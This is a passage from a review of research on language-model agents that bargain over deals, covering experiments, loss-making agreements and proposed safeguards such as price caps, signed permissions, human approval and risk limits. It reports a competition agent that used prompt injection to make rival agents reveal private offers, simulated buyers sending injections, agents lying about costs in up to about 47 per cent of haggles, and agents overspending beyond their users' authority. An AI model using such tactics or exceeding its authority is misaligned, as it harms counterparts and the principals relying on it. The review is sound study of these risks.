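Nearly all the evidence on agents that close deals without a person comes from language-model agents. There seems to be no public record of a classical BDI agent making binding commercial deals on its own, although programs with explicit rules have bargained in research for years, including in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), held every year since 2010. The closest recent comparison is *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a tournament in which rule-based, search-based, learned and language-model negotiators competed for price deals in a market where trading partners could be scarce. The language models lost the large majority of their comparisons with the two strongest other programs. The tournament was not about BDI agents, so it is evidence only that other kinds of program can still beat a language model at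 haggling over a price.

### Bargaining over a wholesale order

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu ran the most detailed test of language-model agents. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller thinks the two are equally likely. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Both agents have the formulas for their profits and are told to reject any contract that would lose them money.

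The buyer's calculation is harder because demand varies. If demand averages 80 and the buyer orders 80 units, it will sometimes have stock left over, and will sell about 76 on average. Its expected revenue is about $4,560, and the goods cost the seller $2,400 to make, so any payment between those figures leaves both sides better off. A buyer that doesn't account for leftover stock would estimate its revenue at $4,800 and might agree to pay $4,700, losing about $140 on average.

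Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does as well as it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the buyer moves first in this equilibrium, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts the seller's offer, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts. Negotiations in this equilibrium last 1.25 rounds on average.

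The experiments covered 9,840 negotiations in total, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The flagship models were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, and the baseline models came from earlier generations.

| | Agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible gains | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
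| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | None |

The agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because every negotiation had a possible profitable contract and agents gained nothing by walking away. No agent had to recognise that it should leave without a deal.

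The agents took longer to reach a deal than they would in equilibrium, partly because of how sellers used their beliefs. Sellers that moved first proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two possible levels of demand, which suits neither kind of buyer. In equilibrium, the seller makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, so it learns from the reply which kind of buyer it faces.

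The loss from delay depends on the discount factor Liang and Xu gave each side, which shrinks the value of a deal with every round that passes. At 0.9, a profit of $1,000 agreed in round three counts as $810, and at 0.4 it counts as $160. After discounting, the agents kept 66.2 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 96.4 per cent for the equilibrium. But two programs can finish a round in seconds, so Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses. The figure would be more realistic if a manager had to approve every offer.

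Most of the loss-making deals came from two baseline models, GPT-4o-mini (36.2 per cent of its deals) and Qwen2.5-14B (20 per cent). Neither reasons step by step before answering. The third baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, can, and 2.9 per cent of its deals were loss-making. The two worst models were also the oldest, so the experiment can't show that reasoning made the difference. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue. In the other 29, the seller accepted less than its production cost, though it could have checked for this with one multiplication.

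The flagship models made no such deals in 720 negotiations, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. When Liang and Xu made flagship models from different companies bargain with each other, one side lost money in 3 of the 1,440 deals, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

### Why the maker and the patience setting mattered

When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. A high buyer's share could mean that a model buys well or that it sells badly. Negotiations between different makers' flagship models help show which. The 60 per cent in the table below is a new calculation from Liang and Xu's results for each pairing.

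| Model | Buyer's share against a copy of itself | Share as buyer against other makers | Share as seller against other makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max did reasonably well as a buyer but poorly as a seller. Its written reasoning suggests that it sold poorly because it tended to add a margin to its costs and respond passively to the buyer, so it did not consider how much the buyer valued the goods. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering its costs. Gemini-3-Pro usually opened by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the gains.

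These habits persisted when Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, so persuasive writing can't fully explain them. They probably come from differences in training, but the experiment doesn't identify which ones. The counterpart's choice of model can therefore change the price a principal gets. GPT-5.2 got 66 per cent of the gains when it bought from Qwen3-Max and 43 per cent when it bought from Gemini-3-Pro.

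The discount factors mattered too, because a side that loses little by waiting can hold out for more. Each agent knew both sides' factors. Buyers got 71 per cent of the gains when their own factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but only 40 per cent when the factors were swapped. In equilibrium the buyers' shares would have been about 91 and 13 per cent, so the actual shares shifted in the right direction but stayed closer to an even split.

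Liang and Xu report that four factors together explained only 15 per cent of the variation in who gained, and that patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained share. Their analysis did not include the maker of the model as a factor. Yet when both sides used copies of the same model, the gap between Alibaba's models and OpenAI's was about as large as the gap between patient and impatient buyers.

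A principal can tell its agent to act as if delay were more or less costly than it really is. When waiting cost the principal little, all nine models did best on average as sellers when given the true figure, but five did better as buyers when given a lower one. However, the counterpart in these tests saw the figure in its own instructions and had no reason to doubt it. A steel merchant would not see the shop's instructions, and would have good reason to doubt the shop's agent if it said it could wait for months.

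### When every possible deal loses money

A harder test is whether an agent walks away when no price suits both sides. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, mostly at Yale, included such cases among the 15,000 negotiations in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Five models from 2025 each negotiated as both buyer and seller with every model, including themselves, over the same 600 products. 200 of these products were worth more to the seller than to the buyer, so any deal would lose money for at least one of them. The researchers instructed the agents to calculate the result of a deal before accepting it.

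Models rarely accepted a loss in the no-deal cases. On average, buyers did so in at most 0.4 per cent of these cases and sellers in between 0 and 2.3 per cent. But two sellers did much worse when OpenAI's o3 was the buyer. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 23 of 200 such cases (11.5 per cent) and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 19 of 200 (9.5 per cent). The reported averages imply that neither model sold at a loss in its 800 no-deal cases with the other four buyers, so a company that had tested GPT-4.1 only against those buyers would have missed the problem.

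When a profitable price existed, o3 also won the largest share of the gains, 47 per cent as a buyer and 77 per cent as a seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then lowered its price quickly enough to close 95.6 per cent of the possible deals. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest and kept only 24 per cent of the gains, yet it closed the fewest deals, at 86.4 per cent. A tournament of five models is too small to show which tactics cause success.

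Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train two smaller models to bargain better. Imitating examples roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up, but the models lost some of the increase in their share. The reward did not distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting one at a loss, so the models learned to close deals.

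In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in simulated shopping, where one agent bought real consumer products from another. Some models got much better deals for their users than others did. The agents also overspent and made unreasonable deals. Overspending is a more basic failure than poor bargaining, because the agent goes beyond what its user authorized.

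### Against people, and by lying

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents with students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. In one exercise, students sold a property to a GPT-5 agent, which took 60.3 per cent of the gains in 68 balanced sessions. The students were always the sellers, so the experiment can't separate GPT-5's skill from any advantage of being the buyer.

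The second exercise, a job offer with several terms to settle, corrected this by assigning roles at random. The students had also just been taught how to handle this kind of negotiation. They took 53.8 per cent of the gains, but with only 40 sessions, the difference from an even split could easily be chance. GPT-5 was therefore competitive with trained people in both exercises, and stronger models have appeared since.

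The agent in the job exercise had two additions that make it look rather like a BDI agent. One tracked the negotiation and what the other side seemed to want, and the other set goals and tactics for each round. Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested these additions by having models bargain with copies of themselves over another job offer. Pairs of students had achieved 87.4 per cent of the maximum joint gains.

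| Model | Without the additions | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The weaker negotiators improved most, and with the additions no model did significantly worse than the students. This is some of the best evidence that explicit notes and goals can help a language model bargain. But the additions had drawbacks for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy at calculating the value of deals fell from 80 to 56.8 per cent, possibly because it had more text to keep track of. A principal would want to check the arithmetic separately.

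Zhu, Cui and colleagues found that most models respected their reservation values in at least 99 per cent of cases, but they had chosen the models partly for this ability. They started with 326 models and excluded those that failed to walk away from a negotiation with no acceptable deal. The results for the 13 that remained are a better guide to how carefully selected agents behave than to how whatever model a company happens to use would behave.

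Models varied widely in how often they lied. When they bargained with each other without the additions, the lie rate was 39.9 per cent for Gemini-3-Pro, 33.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 11.3 per cent for Grok-4. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. The rate for o4-mini-high rose from 6.4 per cent in negotiations over several issues to 46.8 per cent in price haggling, where a claim about costs or a rival offer is hard to check.

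Agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to win slightly more. The gap between always lying and never lying went with about 3 percentage points more of the gains. The figures don't show that the lies caused the advantage, and language models did most of the judging, with some checks by people. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments on used-car sales likewise found that untrained agents benefited little from dishonesty. A company that uses a lying agent could therefore take on legal and commercial risks for very little gain.

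### How much the instructions matter

Many of these differences come from the model, but a principal also writes the agent's instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to compete at writing these prompts. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries, and their agents bargained with one another over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job. Vaccaro and colleagues counted 180,098 negotiations, while Liang and Xu give a later figure of 182,812.

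GPT-4.5 scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and dominance (assertiveness about the agent's own needs). Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, however, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. Warmth therefore helps most when failing to reach a deal would be a serious setback. It helps less if the machine shop has another merchant ready to sell at a good price.

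This result can be consistent with Gemini-2.5-Flash's poor record as an accommodating buyer, because an agent can be friendly without conceding much on price. The warm agents asked more questions and expressed more thanks, neither of which requires a concession. The competition did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways.

One of the agents most successful at claiming value used a prompt injection, a message written so that another language model treats it as an instruction. The agent used it to get its counterparts to reveal what they might offer. If a counterpart then proposed something worse, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from a popular book on negotiation. The attack made counterparts give away private information that their principals would have wanted to protect, and it didn't require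 them to hold a false belief about the world.

The agent ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for how satisfied its counterparts were afterwards, which hurt its place in the competition because satisfaction was rewarded. A merchant selling to the shop only once might not mind leaving it dissatisfied.

The agent that earned the most points in the negotiations over several issues had to set out its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before making any offer. Its prompt also required it to keep this analysis hidden. A classical BDI agent would start with most of that information in its beliefs and desires. We can't tell from one winning prompt which of these steps helped, but the result is consistent with the improvement that Zhu, Cui and colleagues got from explicit notes and goals.

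### Deals with real goods and money

The agents in all these experiments bargained over imaginary deals, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when agents traded employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system, where nobody could intervene or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the volunteers exchanged the goods.

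Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the trades from only one, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the others, about half the volunteers had agents that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the four markets, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent and bought for $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

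The volunteers did not seem to notice the difference, rating deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could be due to chance. A principal that judges an agent by its own satisfaction could keep losing money without knowing it, as Larrick and Wu found with people who overestimated their share of the gains.

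Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. This doesn't contradict the results of Vaccaro and colleagues, since an effect that shows up in 180,000 negotiations could easily go undetected in a market with 69 people.

One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had accurately inferred his taste from an interview of less than ten minutes, but apparently did not know what he owned. Better beliefs about the seller would not have prevented the purchase.

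The trades were real, but the evidence is not independent, because Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff. These colleagues also had little reason to exploit each other. Anthropic notes that it does not think companies should leave people out of the process when they use agents.

Large companies already use automated negotiators with suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*, a trade-press article, names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone and describes the contracts as real and binding. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers over "tail spend", the many small contracts that buyers don't have time to negotiate one by one. They cite Pactum's own website.

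Such accounts are good evidence that companies use these systems, but weaker evidence that the systems bargain well. To judge that, an outsider would also need to know how many suppliers refused, how the prices compared with those human buyers got, and how often deals turned out badly. The vendor and its customer both have reasons to publish favourable answers first.

Walmart's record may also cover more than one kind of agent. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an article about its automated negotiations from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so the programme predates most of today's language-model agents. Companies often surround their negotiators with approval rules, cost checks and human sign-off, so success at Walmart would be evidence about a whole system rather than an agent acting alone. Liang and Xu deliberately left these controls out of their experiment to measure the models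 themselves.

### How close these tests come to high stakes

The largest sums appear in simulations. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) includes a house sale in which the buyer values the house at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000. Four small OpenAI models each bargained with copies of themselves 100 times, and the researchers compared them with people who had done a similar exercise. The people adjusted to their counterpart and the situation, while the models tended to fix on one end of the range of acceptable prices, even when the researchers changed which side had more power. Newer models may adapt better, but a high price in the instructions did not make these models more careful.

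| Evidence | Typical deal | Real money? |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | Wholesale order, about $1,200 to $4,600 | No |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Consumer goods, about $20 to $2,000 | No |
| *LLM Rationalis?* | House, about $230,000 | No |
| Zhu, Cui and colleagues | Property, job offer, licence or service | No |
| Anthropic | Second-hand item, about $20 | Yes |
| Walmart and Pactum | Small supplier contract | Yes |

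None of these cases combines real money with a large, binding contract that would be hard to undo, and none involves a crisis between governments. Bergemann and colleagues found no tendency for agents to accept more losses on expensive goods than on cheap ones. That is mildly reassuring, but they compared only products for which a profitable price existed, and losses on those were rare at every price. The comparison left out products with no profitable price, where o3 had pushed weaker sellers into losses.

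A low failure rate is safer to rely on for many small deals than for one large one. In Liang and Xu's main test and their test between makers, flagship models made 3 loss-making deals out of 2,160, or about 0.14 per cent. At that rate, a company that placed 10,000 small orders could expect about 14 bad ones and would hardly notice. A shop that signs one ten-year contract bears the whole risk in a single deal. It also can't assume the same rate will apply, because three failures are too few to measure the rate precisely and a tougher counterpart could raise it.

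The rate also leaves out most of the losses that false beliefs can cause. Liang and Xu told the agents the retail price, the production cost and the true distribution of demand, so an agent only had to calculate correctly to avoid a loss. In a real ten-year contract, nobody can supply those figures with certainty. A buyer agent that expects to sell 80 units a month when demand is only 40 can sign a ruinous deal even if it calculates correctly and follows all its instructions.

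## Which limits and human checks have been proposed?

A principal can cap what its agent may sign, have a person approve the deal, make the agent give extra weight to bad outcomes, bring in a neutral intermediary, or rely on the law to undo a mistake. Caps are the simplest safeguard and have some of the clearest test results. They stop an agent from accepting a price its principal has ruled out, but not from paying too much within the cap. None of the other safeguards reliably detects a false belief about the counterpart. Researchers developed most of them for language-model agents, but many would also work with a classical BDI agent because they check the agent's messages rather than its reasoning.

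### Price limits and profit checks

A hard limit is ordinary code between the agent and the outside world. For the steel buyer, it could read the price in each draft message and block any acceptance above €960 a tonne. It works even if the agent acts against its own conclusions, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining games. A profit check also calculates what the deal is worth, so it would block a deal in which the merchant quotes €950 and adds €25 for delivery, which a cap on the quoted price would allow.

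*Organizational Control Layer* (2026) tests such limits on seller agents running on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.5. The researchers created 50 simulated buyers to cause trouble. Some invented personal crises to push the price below the seller's minimum, and others asked for bank details, sent prompt injections, refused to say what they wanted or wasted time. The control layer cut the share of negotiations in which sellers took a forbidden action from 88 per cent to nearly zero, and raised the share that ended in a permitted deal from 12 to 96 per cent.

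The buyers were all designed to be difficult, so 88 per cent is not a failure rate for ordinary trade. Part of the improvement follows from how the layer works. When a seller with a minimum of $90 tried to offer $85, the code changed the offer to $90. A deal at $90 counted as a success, although it earned the seller nothing. The study's separate measure of the seller's reward subtracts 0.1 for each round, so a deal at the minimum after five rounds would score −0.5.

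Correcting the price in this way could also reveal the seller's limit. A buyer that keeps demanding less may get $90 in reply every time and work out that $90 is the minimum. Code that blocked the offer and made the agent write another would reveal less.

A tighter limit prevents some overpayment but also rules out some good deals. If the shop lowers its cap from €960 to €920, its agent can't pay €955 to a merchant that would have taken €885. It also can't buy from a merchant whose minimum is €930, even when the alternative costs €960. The tests of the control layer showed a similar trade-off. Strict checks made agents less flexible when the constraints on a deal were tight.

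The code can also enforce only the limits that somebody has given it. A price cap does not prevent a heavy withdrawal penalty, and if the shop limits each order to €38,400, its agent could still place ten of them. A profit check is reliable only if its figures are correct. If the agent wrongly believes that every other merchant charges €1,000, a price of €980 will count as a saving.

### Signed permissions

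A merchant may want proof that the agent has authority to buy anything at all. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers, recommends three checks before a business acts on an agent's request:

1. Verify the digital signature of whoever operates the agent.
2. Check that the person's permission covers this exact action and hasn't expired.
3. Apply the business's own limits, including a fresh "are you sure?" to the person before anything unusual or irreversible.

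The business then sends the person a receipt, so they can see what the agent did and challenge it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in 2025, applies signed permission to payments and calls the signed records "mandates".

These checks can stop an impostor or an agent that exceeds its authority. Because the business receiving the request runs them, they still work if somebody has hijacked the agent. Loosemore points out that some agents act through the customer's own browser and may look exactly like the customer. These agents present no signed permission, so the business has to rely on limits and confirmations.

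If the shop signs a permission to pay "up to €960 a tonne" and the merchant can read it, the merchant learns the shop's reservation value, which is a problem in bargaining but not when prices are fixed. A bank or trading platform could hold the permission and confirm only that it covers the final price. The shop could instead sign the final price, but then somebody there has to approve each deal. In either case, the signature proves that the shop authorised the purchase but doesn't show whether the purchase was wise.

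### Asking a person before committing

Zhao and Li (2025), in *GAIA*, propose a system in which a language-model agent gathers information and explores terms, while a person keeps control of commitments. Their example is a manufacturer that negotiates with twenty suppliers at once. The agent can ask questions and draft proposals, but it needs approval to agree on a price, a volume or exclusive terms.

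In the first stage, screening, the agent asks a broad opening question and then works through a checklist of facts it needs. For steel, these might be the grade, quantity, delivery date, safety certificate, payment terms and warranty. GAIA measures progress by dividing the number of known facts by the number required. An agent that knows four of the six scores 0.67, so if the threshold is 0.7, it must ask at least one more question before it can bargain.

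During bargaining, the system checks every draft message for anything that might commit the principal. In one of Zhao and Li's examples, the agent may discuss prices between $50,000 and $60,000 but must ask a person if the supplier wants $62,000. It may write "We're exploring options" but not promise to order 500 units by Friday. A second AI, the critic, can suggest improvements to the agent's messages, and the person can correct them, with the person's corrections taking priority.

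The negotiation ends in a deal, no deal, a timeout or a referral to the person. Zhao and Li also set four rules that every negotiation should obey:

- The agent never starts bargaining below the information threshold.
- The information score never falls.
- Every message passes the safety check or goes to a person.
- If the counterpart keeps replying and the system remains confident enough in its checks, the talks end after a finite number of rounds.

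The checklist should prevent an agent from bargaining over steel before it knows the grade. But it doesn't check whether answers are true, so a false answer raises the score as much as a true one. It also gives every item the same weight, so an agent that knows everything on the list except whether the steel has a safety certificate scores 0.83 and can start bargaining.

Another weakness is GAIA's rule that the score never falls. If the merchant says on Monday that it has forty tonnes in stock and sells half on Wednesday, GAIA still counts the stock as known. A BDI agent that revises its beliefs could drop the old figure and return to screening. An engineer could combine GAIA with such an agent by making the checklist a condition of the agent's bargaining plans and testing it again before each offer. A model checker could then prove that a classical agent never bargains while a checklist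 item is missing.

Detecting commitments is harder because people can agree to something in many ways. Zhao and Li acknowledge that a filter trained on some phrases may miss others. They illustrate GAIA with worked examples from procurement, property and staffing and propose a plan for testing it, so whether it improves real negotiations is still unknown.

### Sending only the risky deals to people

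A company with many negotiations can have people review only some of them. *Organizational Control Layer* describes an e-commerce system in which software assesses the risk of each interaction, then sends low-risk cases to payment and high-risk cases to human customer service. The control layer can approve, revise or block each action an agent proposes, or refer it to a higher authority. It records the reason so that someone can examine the decision later.

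In the experiment with the 50 difficult buyers, the code automatically corrected actions that needed a referral, as it did in changing $85 to $90. The experiment therefore did not test the human part of this design. The results support automatic limits, but they don't show whether people would have decided the risky cases well or how long they would have taken.

### Bottlenecks and rubber stamps

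The main objection to human approval is that people can't keep up. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce, so staff have built tools to monitor the agents' work. A purchasing manager who spent five minutes on each of 100 deals a day would need more than eight hours. Having software pick out the five riskiest deals for review would cut this to 25 minutes, but the manager would never see a bad deal that the software had rated as safe.

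Human approval can also become a formality. If one deal in a thousand is bad, a reviewer may approve hundreds of good ones before seeing a bad one, and may have stopped reading closely by then. A company can measure this by occasionally inserting a deal it knows is bad and recording how often reviewers notice.

Even a careful reviewer can only judge the evidence available. In Cao and Kiang's aircraft sale, for example, the seller's log did not contain the better deal. If the steel-buying agent writes the summary for its manager, it will repeat its own mistakes about the merchant. The manager needs information from another source, such as a rival quote or a second estimate of the merchant's costs by someone who hasn't seen the agent's reasoning.

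The objection that human review creates a bottleneck is strongest for many small orders, where an hour of review might cost more than the mistake it prevents. It is much weaker for a ten-year contract. A shop that signs one such contract a decade can spend several days reviewing it, and its reviewers won't have seen enough of them to approve them out of habit. But the review has to come before the binding acceptance, and the shop must be willing to lose the deal if the merchant refuses to wait.

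### Giving weight to the worst cases

An agent that maximises its average gain may accept a small risk of ruin. One remedy is to make it consider conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 per cent. If *L* is the loss and *α* is 0.95, then

CVaR*α*(*L*) = E[*L* | *L* > VaR*α*(*L*)]

Here VaR, or value at risk, is the loss that marks the start of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. CVaR is the average loss beyond that point.

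Suppose the merchant offers the shop two long-term contracts. The first has a low price but a heavy penalty for withdrawal. The second costs more but lets the shop cancel.

| Contract | 95% of cases | 4% of cases | 1% of cases | Overall average | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty | Gain €60,000 | Lose €100,000 | Lose €600,000 | Gain €47,000 | Lose €200,000 |
| Right to cancel | Gain €40,000 | Lose €20,000 | Lose €20,000 | Gain €37,000 | Lose €20,000 |

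For the first contract, the average of the worst 5 per cent is (4 × €100,000 + 1 × €600,000) / 5, or €200,000. An agent that looks only at the overall average picks this contract. An agent with a CVaR limit of €50,000 has to pick the second, giving up €10,000 on average to protect against a loss that could close the shop.

The method depends on the agent's beliefs about what could go wrong. If the agent overlooks the €600,000 loss and expects to lose €100,000 in every bad case, its estimate of CVaR falls from €200,000 to €100,000. The agent also needs explicit probabilities, which a hybrid or a classical BDI agent with graded beliefs can supply. A language-model agent would first have to state its probabilities, and these might have little effect on its decision.

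### A test on a simulated phone network

In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G*, Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) tried CVaR on two hybrid agents that negotiated how to divide the radio bandwidth and computing power of a simulated 6G mobile network. One agent represented ordinary broadband traffic, which could tolerate a delay of 50 milliseconds, and the other represented urgent traffic, with a limit of 10 milliseconds. They negotiated for up to five rounds, and each was also meant to save energy.

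Chergui and colleagues studied agents that negotiate how to divide network capacity. Before each proposal, an agent simulated its part of the network to predict a range of possible delays. A small language model then suggested a division, and a conventional control algorithm adjusted it to meet the agent's limits. They compared agents that used only the average delay with agents that used conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average delay in the worst cases.

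| | Average delay | CVaR and other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the urgent traffic's limit in 200 negotiations | 11 | 0 |
| Typical energy saving | 26% to 30% | 2% to 15% |

The cautious agents avoided the breaches by holding on to more capacity than they usually needed. CVaR may not be the only reason, because these agents also aimed for 80 per cent of the permitted delay, gave up capacity only when they had far too much, and raised their estimate of the risk when the simulation's results seemed uncertain. The experiment didn't test these features separately.

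Two hundred negotiations are also too few to establish extreme reliability. Even with no breaches in 200, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, while urgent traffic of this kind may need to meet its limit 99.999 per cent of the time. The results for the other agents are also hard to reconcile. Chergui and colleagues report that 99.999 per cent of these agents' urgent traffic had a delay below 7.4 milliseconds, but also that the agents broke the 10-millisecond limit in 11 of the 200 trials.

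In *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (2026), agents also negotiate over CVaR, with a very large penalty for breaking the limit. If delays follow an exponential distribution, the worst 1 in 100,000 last about 12.5 times as long as the average, so keeping them within 10 milliseconds requires an average delay of about 0.8 milliseconds. Keeping delays that low uses a lot of capacity, and two cautious agents may together demand more than the network has. The protocol then forces them to concede, which can cause the breaches they were trying to avoid.

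Unlike a buyer and a merchant, the two agents share a network and have no reason to lie about it. The 6G results are therefore evidence about bargaining under random conditions, not about deception.

### When should an agent ask for help?

An agent could also refer a decision to a person when its posterior gives substantial probability to several possibilities. For example, the steel buyer might be unsure whether the merchant is tough or conceding. But asking takes time, so the agent should ask only if the answer could improve the offer enough to justify the delay.

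The buyer's final offer, described earlier, shows how to calculate this. When the two types of merchant are equally likely, the buyer's best offer is €890, which gains it €35 a tonne on average. If it knew the merchant's type, it would offer €920 to a tough merchant and €890 to a conceding one, and gain €43.50 a tonne on average. The answer is therefore worth €8.50 a tonne, or €340 on forty tonnes. After two small concessions, the buyer is 92 per cent sure that the merchant is tough, and the answer is worth only about €70.

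If a manager's time would cost €100, the buyer should ask in the first case but not the second. These figures are upper limits, because the manager might not know the answer either. The size of the deal can matter more than the agent's uncertainty. On an order a hundred times as large, the answer would be worth about €7,000 even if the buyer were 92 per cent sure.

This safeguard fails if the agent's confidence has little to do with its accuracy, as *Mind or Message?* found for one language model. Chergui and colleagues' confidence score has a related weakness. They calculate it as

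confidence = max(0, 1 − *σ* / *μ*)

where *μ* is the average predicted delay and *σ* is its standard deviation. With an average of 4 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 1, the score is 0.75. Because this is below 0.9, the agent divides its CVaR by the score, so 6 milliseconds becomes 8. The score measures how closely the predictions agree with one another, not whether they are right. A simulation that wrongly assumed there would be no busy periods could produce very similar predictions and a high score.

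Deception makes the problem worse, because a successful lie makes the agent more confident in a wrong answer. If a merchant who tends to concede pretends to be tough, the shop's agent becomes less likely to ask for help. A principal should therefore also require approval under conditions that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as a long contract, a large withdrawal penalty or a new supplier.

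### A neutral go-between

These safeguards each protect only one side, but a neutral intermediary can look for a deal that is better for both. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested an "information fiduciary", a third party that each side can confide in and that must not use the information against them. People negotiated, and a language model, GPT-4.1, acted as the fiduciary.

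The researchers recruited 344 people online and put them in pairs to negotiate the sale of a web domain. In the treatment group, each member of a pair that had reached a deal then talked privately to the fiduciary. It asked what mattered to them and wrote a revised contract, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it. The control group kept their first deal.

A party has more reason to be open after the price is settled. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch would hide the deadline during bargaining, because the seller could use it to demand more. Revealing the deadline is much less risky once there is a deal to fall back on, and the seller may also want a quick sale. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of procurement auctions in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most. The suppliers recommended that location 42 per cent of the time when asked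 before the auction and 94 per cent of the time when asked after winning.

Both sides accepted the revised contract in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 per cent. One side rejected it in nine pairs and both did in one. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the final agreement averaged 5.64 in the treatment group and 4.90 in the control group. An earlier negotiation system tried the same idea, calculating improvements from preferences that people had entered before bargaining, but only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it.

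The fiduciary kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. It mostly added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements included any such terms.

Yang and Nyarko take the acceptance rate as a sign that the fiduciary routinely found deals that helped at least one side without hurting the other. That is plausible, but the experiment measured opinions rather than the value of each contract, so people may have accepted terms that merely sounded sensible. The control group also had no interview after bargaining, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed. The stakes were low, with a bonus of at most $3.

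A fiduciary that knew both sides' preferences could have helped in Cao and Kiang's aircraft sale, where both companies would have preferred a higher price with a longer warranty. But reaching that deal requires changing the price, because changing the warranty alone would help only the buyer or only the seller. A fiduciary that almost never changed the price would probably have missed the deal.

It would also do little for a principal that had already agreed to pay too much, because the counterpart can refuse any lower price. If both sides expect a second stage, they may hold back concessions in the first to have something left to trade. The experiment doesn't show how language-model agents would behave in that position, or whether they would tell the fiduciary the truth.

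### Norms for agents that bargain

Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), which draws on a *Financial Times* story published that October. The company has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also considering how often an agent should check in with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Another account of the story, 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), adds that Anthropic is studying norms for how models should negotiate with one another. Both accounts rely on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

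An agent's loyalty to its owner can conflict with fairness to others. In an experiment that September, 201 Anthropic employees had agents trade books for them. According to 凤凰网, some cooperative agents accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get a book. An owner might approve of that at work but not in a salary negotiation.

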